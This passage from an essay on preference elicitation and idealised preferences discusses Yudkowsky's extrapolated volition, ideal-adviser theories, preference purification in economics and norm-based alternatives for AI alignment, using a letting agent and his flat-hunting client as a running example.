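Asking works best when a person has a real preference but lacks the words for it. Instructions still leave out much of the preference, as Ellis and Huang's lotteries suggest, but comparisons don't need words, and an interview or a draft can offer words for the person to accept or correct. The agent should begin with pairs of described flats in which size, noise and location vary separately, draft a sentence or two from her picks, and only then ask her about cafés and neighbours. If he asked first, his questions could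 influence her picks.

If the truth is unwelcome, a person has a reason to hide it when asked. Promising confidentiality or having a machine ask the questions may help if the person is misleading others. In a 2014 study by Gale Lucas and colleagues, people who believed that a computer was interviewing them about their health were less afraid of revealing themselves than people who believed that a human was controlling it. Neither method helps much with self-deception. Comparisons can reveal what someone choosing between flats won't admit to herself, if the pairs give her an excuse for her choice, such as a balcony or a larger kitchen. But the Bradley-Terry formula would then hide the pattern in her choices, because it gives each flat a single score.

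Asking misleads most when a person has no definite preference, because nearly every method will return an answer anyway. The reward model produces a score, the interview a paragraph, and Edelman's method a card. The agent can guard against this by repeating some of the pairs, accepting "it depends", and treating a changed answer as information instead of an error. He may find that she has firm preferences about damp and rent but is undecided about almost everything else.

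If someone looking for a home has never decided how much quiet she would give up for a central location, an hour of good questions from her estate agent may lead her to decide. She will then be able to say what she wants, but the agent can't claim to have discovered a preference she already had. If he had asked about the rooms first, she might have decided the other way.

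## Should we look for what people would want on reflection?

The letting agent has watched the woman and questioned her, but her choices and answers both reflect her mistakes as well as her wishes. He could instead look for the flat she would choose if she had heard the street at midnight, lived for a year in both districts and thought hard about the difference. An *idealised preference* is what a person would want under better conditions, such as full information and careful reflection. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have all proposed it as the right target and have met similar difficulties.

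### The diamond in the other box

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagines that Fred has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. A helper who knows this and hands over box A has done what Fred asked without helping him. Yudkowsky uses the word *volition* for the sense in which Fred wants box B. A helper who knows Fred's volition still has to decide whether to tell him where the diamond is, give him box B, secretly move the diamond to box A, or let him open the wrong box so that he takes more care next time.

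The year before, on a mailing list, Yudkowsky had tried to put the idea into a formula. Suppose *U*(*x*) is how much a person wants outcome *x*, *P*(*x*|*a*) is how likely they think it is if they take action *a*, and *F*(*x*|*a*) is how likely it really is. Then

decision = the *a* with the highest Σ *U*(*x*)*P*(*x*|*a*)

volition = the *a* with the highest Σ *U*(*x*)*F*(*x*|*a*).

Wei Dai objected that a person's choices don't reveal the *U* that the second line needs, because for any pair of *U* and *P*, infinitely many other pairs lead to the same choices in every situation (quoted in Yudkowsky 2003, *Constructing volition*). Suppose the real chance that the diamond is in box A is 40%. One possible Fred thinks it is 70% and wants the diamond equally wherever it is. Another thinks it is 50%, but he would value anything he wins more if the diamond turned out to be in box A, because he would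 take that as a sign of luck.

| | Worth of a diamond if it is in A, and if it is in B | Value of each box by his own estimate | Value of each box at the real chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fred who thinks 70% | 1 and 1 | A 0.7, B 0.3 | A 0.4, B 0.6 |
| Fred who thinks 50% | 1.4 and 0.6 | A 0.7, B 0.3 | A 0.56, B 0.36 |

Both Freds ask for box A and would make the same choice in any bet about where the diamond is. But the Fred whose estimate is 70% has a volition for box B, while the other has a volition for box A.

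Yudkowsky admitted he hadn't checked the mathematics, but replied that he didn't mean to rely on choices alone. He wanted to look inside people's heads and find out which processes estimate likelihoods and which generate liking. Even without that, people make sensible guesses about what others want. Suppose someone can have chocolate ice cream if a spinner that is one-tenth red lands on red, or vanilla if a spinner that is nine-tenths red does, and they choose the first. They may have strange beliefs about spinners, but most people would conclude that they prefer chocolate.

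That guess is probably right, but it depends on an assumption about what people are like, which the theorem about planners and rewards implies we could not learn from any record of behaviour. Brain scans should help with beliefs. A scan might show whether the woman thinks the central flats are quiet, but it is harder to see how it could show which of the things she likes are lapses.

### Three ropes and a teddy bear

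In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI acting on behalf of everybody should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they want to be and had grown up further together, as far as their wishes agree. Fred's box is a case of knowing more. Thinking faster would help a person who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who would see after another week of thought that three ropes and a teddy bear were enough. The extrapolation has people grow up together because nobody develops values in isolation. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, gives an example of where agreement might end. Nearly everyone might want not to become paperclips, but still disagree about the best pizza toppings.

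Yudkowsky named several ways such an extrapolation can go wrong. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. *Muddle* is how far the result contradicts itself, as when someone wouldn't want a banana if he had one but would complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. The distance is short if the woman would reject the central flat after one night of noise from the bar below, and much longer if she would reject it only after ten years of reading about architecture.

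Yudkowsky would let people's far-off future selves forbid things more readily than demand them. If those selves turned out to value cheesecake for reasons nobody today could understand, that might be a reason to stop anyone destroying cheesecakes, but not to fill people's lives with them. He is stricter about friends, who he thinks shouldn't extrapolate each other's wishes beyond the point where the other would readily agree, because people are bad at it and too fond of running one another's lives. By that standard, if the woman has heard the agent's case for the suburbs and still disagrees, the agent should accept her decision.

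### An adviser who has lived every life

Moral philosophers had already been debating a similar idea. In 1986, Peter Railton proposed that what is good for a person is what he would want himself to want if he had full and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances and made no errors of reasoning. Railton wrote "want himself to want" because the informed self has different needs. For example, a woman who knew every street wouldn't want a map, but she would want her ordinary self to have one. Philosophers call such views *ideal-adviser theories*. Because these theories define what is good for someone, one clear case of the informed self giving bad advice would refute them, whereas extrapolation is a practical method and only has to be approximately right most of the time.

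David Sobel raised several objections in 1994. The adviser has to know from the inside what each possible life would be like, but living one life can change how she experiences the next. After forty years in the city, she might find the suburbs unbearably dull, though she would have judged them differently if they had come first. Letting her forget each life before the next one starts only postpones the problem, because she has to remember them all at the end to compare them. A person's outlook also changes with age, so idealising her at 25 and at 50 would produce two advisers, who might disagree. And an adviser used to far richer lives might see the person's actual life as people see life after severe brain damage, and think she would be better off dead.

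Some defenders of extrapolation would handle the disagreement by creating many versions of the person, extrapolated from different ages along different paths, and letting them vote and trade. This would give the agent good advice when the versions agree, but otherwise the answer depends on which versions vote and how much each vote counts, and the woman's own preferences may not determine either.

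Connie Rosati added two objections in 1995, which Norlin (1995) sets out in the review *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. One is that a person may not care what her adviser wants. The adviser needs empathy to understand how the person's bluntness hurts her friends. If the person has no empathy, the adviser's wishes may move her no more than an imaginary chocolate lover's wishes move someone who hates chocolate. Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, has a similar worry about economists who try to satisfy a person's perfectly rational self, since the result could leave the actual person indifferent or deeply upset.

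Rosati also doubts that such an adviser could exist. A person can choose between liquorice and peach ice cream using the tastes they already have, but choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness means choosing which sensibilities to have. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to change so completely between them that no constant person would remain to prefer one to the other.

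Norlin answers that Rosati hasn't shown the adviser to be impossible, and that her objections apply only if the adviser knows everything. They might not apply to an adviser who knew only as much as the actual person is capable of knowing. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies to Rosati by counting a person's ideals among her present motives. A blunt woman who would like to be kinder then already has a reason to listen to a kind adviser, but a blunt woman without that wish doesn't. The letting agent needs only Norlin's limited adviser, because he can take his client to the bar at midnight but can't give her another personality.

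### Joe and the cream cake

Economists who study irrational choices have their own version, called *preference purification*. They treat a person's inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, for example, appeal to what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

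Looking for what people would want on reflection works when there is an independent standard for identifying mistakes. Some energy suppliers sell the same product on different tariffs, and a customer who picks the more expensive one has made a mistake. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt that this approach works without such a standard. In one experiment they discuss, students who had just received a free coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. The difference looks irrational, but it doesn't show which valuation is the mistake.

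Infante and colleagues also imagine a man called Joe, who takes either cream cake or fruit in a cafeteria, depending on which is displayed more prominently. To find out what Joe prefers, they introduce SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control but otherwise feels as Joe does. SuperReasoner knows how much good the fruit would do him and how much he would enjoy the cake. He could rank the two dishes if there were a formula for combining those facts, but nobody has given a reason to think there is one. He still feels drawn to the more prominent dish, and he makes no error of reasoning by taking it. So even if Joe reasoned without mistakes, he might still choose whichever dish was more prominent.

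Infante and colleagues conclude that economists who expect a single answer are assuming an *inner rational agent*, somebody inside Joe who has complete and consistent preferences and would act on them if ordinary human psychology didn't interfere. Hausman replied that he needed no such agent to conclude that Joe's health and appearance matter more to him than sweets, because Joe worries about them and deeply regrets his sugar binges.

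Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *'On the Econ within'*, answer that this is only the opinion Joe holds when he looks at his waistline in the mirror. In the cafeteria, he thinks that small pleasures and spontaneity matter too, and if he had come out without enough money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat fruit. Asking him which opinion is truly his doesn't help, since his answer may depend on whether he is at the mirror or in the cafeteria.

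Some regrets are better evidence than others, though. If Joe regrets the cake that evening, the next morning and at the end of the month, and never regrets the fruit, most people would trust the regret. However, they would be counting how often he holds each view, which favors the regret because he spends far more of his life away from cafeterias than in them.

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, argues that economists can give up the inner agent and keep purification by relying on *structural rationality*, which depends on whether a person's preferences fit together. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, uses the example of a search for a flat to show that this still leaves a gap.

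| Flat | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium distance |

A woman who prefers whichever of two flats is better on more features will take D over C, E over D and C over E, so her preferences form a circle. Suppose rationality requires her to break the circle, which Grace would question. As with the student in the money pump, consistency alone doesn't determine which preference she should reverse. If she has never settled how much extra commuting a larger flat is worth, her own attitudes don't determine it either. Thoma argues that even if she ought to have a precise ranking, it doesn't follow that an economist can measure one before she has settled on it.

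Infante and colleagues recount that the statistician Leonard Savage once had to make such a correction himself. His answers to two of Allais's questions about gambles broke a rule in his own theory of rational choice. He then rewrote the gambles as draws from 100 numbered tickets and saw that the same 11 tickets decided both questions. He changed his second answer, though changing the first instead would have made him just as consistent.

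Thoma warns that economists who fill such gaps for other people are likely to bring in their own values, for example by assuming that everybody really prefers the healthier snack. They could instead report that the ranking is indeterminate. If they want to apply an objective standard, they should do so openly and under democratic control.

### A month to think about it

Suppose the letting agent gave the woman a month to reflect. If she has never decided between quiet and a central location, her conclusion could depend on whether she thought first about streets or about rooms, as it could in an interview. Either way, she would feel she had found out what she had wanted all along. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the general problem. If a conclusion is right just because reflection ended there, then reflection could end in maximising bricks, and that would be right too. Carlsmith prefers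 to think of ethics as a way of deciding what to do.

*Collective Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) similarly proposed that an AI should ask what extrapolated humanity would decide, rather than what it would want, because people don't work by maximising utility. But if the woman hasn't decided yet, the decision is hers to make. Yudkowsky accepts this for humanity as a whole, and wants the AI to leave options open and wait where the future depends on choices that people haven't made. The letting agent could do the same by finding her a six-month lease.

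If she wants a smart address and is ashamed of wanting it, someone has to decide whether her ideals or her actions should give way. Hanson asked the same question about people in general. Yudkowsky considers a harder version, in which Fred has decided to kill Steve. Fred says his reason is that Steve hurts people, but in fact he hates Steve. He also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he hopes to become a being of pure energy who hates nobody. Yudkowsky asks how Fred would develop. Fred would learn that beings of pure energy are a myth, but his wish to be free of hatred would grow stronger, and with less hatred he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

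Yudkowsky's rule is to count only the desires that a person would want counted, so a person's disapproval of a desire can exclude it. This protects Steve, and murder is an easy case because nearly everyone prefers Fred's ideal to his urge. The woman's case is harder, because she might come to think either that snobbery was beneath her or that she had been ashamed of a harmless pleasure. The rule would be less welcome when applied to a man who believed in racial purity but was friendly to all his neighbours, because it could exclude his friendliness. He might give up his ideal as he learned more, but nothing in the procedure guarantees it.

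Reflection should work best if she has a real preference and lacks only the words for it. She should then arrive at the same kind of flat, and recognise the same description of it, whether she starts by thinking about streets or rooms, just as English speakers work out the same rule for ordering adjectives from different phrases. But students who analysed why they liked each jam gave ratings that agreed less with the experts' than other students' ratings did. A month spent looking for reasons might therefore lead her away from what she likes, and she would probably do better to spend that month staying in flats.

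### Ant larvae and classical music

An adviser who extrapolates from the woman as she is now tries to predict what she would come to want. Other writers think people find out what they value, or come to value it, only by living.

The AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell think that people learn about their own values much as they learn about anything else, with feelings such as pleasure and disgust as the evidence. Their example is escamoles, a dish made of ant larvae. Someone tastes it, enjoys it and concludes that it is good. He then hears what it is and feels disgusted, which counts against it. On reflection, he realises that any insect in his mouth would disgust him, whatever his values were, so he discounts the feeling. In the same way, a wet pavement is weaker evidence of rain once someone knows that the sprinkler was on.

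This fits the way people talk when they discover that a job they thought they wanted is dull. It also explains how someone can be wrong about what they want without hiding anything. But while real rain causes a wet pavement, it is less clear that there are real values behind the feelings. One reader objected that a person could attribute the same pleasure to his values or to a fault in his reward system, and that no evidence could show which was right. Another thought that a teenager who gives up an ideal has changed his values rather than discovered ones he already had, just as wine changes when it matures.

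Wentworth and Lorell accept that people may only reason as though they had such values. The best defence of their view compares values to a computer-generated apple on a television screen. The apple doesn't exist, but a viewer can predict that the spot on its skin will still be there in a minute, and if half the screen turns blue, he will blame the television rather than think the apple has changed. Values would similarly be a steady pattern in what a person finds rewarding. The woman could learn about this pattern by living in different flats, provided that living in them didn't change it.

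Callard thinks that people can also acquire new values. In Minds Almost Meeting's *Aspiration*, she tells Hanson that *aspiration* is coming to value something new for its own sake, partly through one's own efforts. For example, someone aspires when she dimly senses that there is something in classical music and listens closely to hear it. Someone who tries to enjoy exercise because it is healthy isn't aspiring, because she already values health. Callard adds that people who value something tend to be articulate about it. If so, the woman may have nothing to say about the city because she has only partly come to value it.

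Hanson suspects that the values were there all along. For example, a man who thinks he hates mushrooms might enjoy them in a lasagne, then in a sauce and finally on their own, and realise that he likes them. He would have liked them 12 years earlier if he had tried them, so he has discovered what sort of person he is. Callard answers that a student also had the potential to understand mathematics all along, but still had to learn it.

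Hanson is more convincing about mushrooms, where one mouthful is nearly enough, than about music, which takes effort. Of two people who start with the same tastes, only the one who makes the effort may come to love music. An ideal adviser could try to predict where the effort would lead, but would first have to decide whether to assume the person makes it. Always assuming this would be a mistake, because people can push too hard, as Callard says some do when they are determined to fall in love.

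### What a letting agent owes his client

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues against using preferences, idealised or not, as the general target for AI systems. Followers of the usual approach, which the paper calls *preferentist*, model people as roughly maximising a score, treat maximising such a score as the standard of rationality, and build AI to satisfy one person's preferences or the combined preferences of many. The paper objects that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, that some values may have no common measure, and that preferences change over time and conflict across contexts. It proposes that each AI system follow norms suited to its role, such as that of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system negotiate and agree on those norms.

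The letting agent already has a role of this kind. He should be honest about damp, pass on every offer, show the woman what she asks for, tell her what she keeps choosing, and not use a balcony to tempt her into a flat she can't afford. He can do all this without knowing what she would want after a lifetime of reflection.

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, build on this criticism. They read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most don't define values and use preferences as a stand-in. Doing so risks reducing complicated ideas that depend on culture to a choice between two options. They also fear that people will have fewer ways to contest the result as researchers replace human raters with AI models. The sample probably exaggerates the pattern, because it was drawn from papers that cite four well-known works on training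 AI, most of them about learning from human feedback, where preferences are likely to come up.

Defenders of preferences can reply that people negotiate norms based on what they want, so someone still has to find out what they want. People who can't say what they want will do badly in the negotiation. Norms can also be unjust. Estate agents in American cities once steered black buyers away from white districts, and their profession's rules encouraged this. The requirement that everyone affected agree to a norm would have ruled this out, but few professions have ever met that requirement.

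Norms also leave some choices that only preferences can settle. Suppose the agent has forty flats listed and time to show the woman three. Even if he is honest, he has to guess which three she would like. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learning from preferences in narrow tasks where people are willing to trade off their values against one another. Choosing three flats is probably such a task, if she is willing to tell him how much quiet she would give up for a shorter walk to work.
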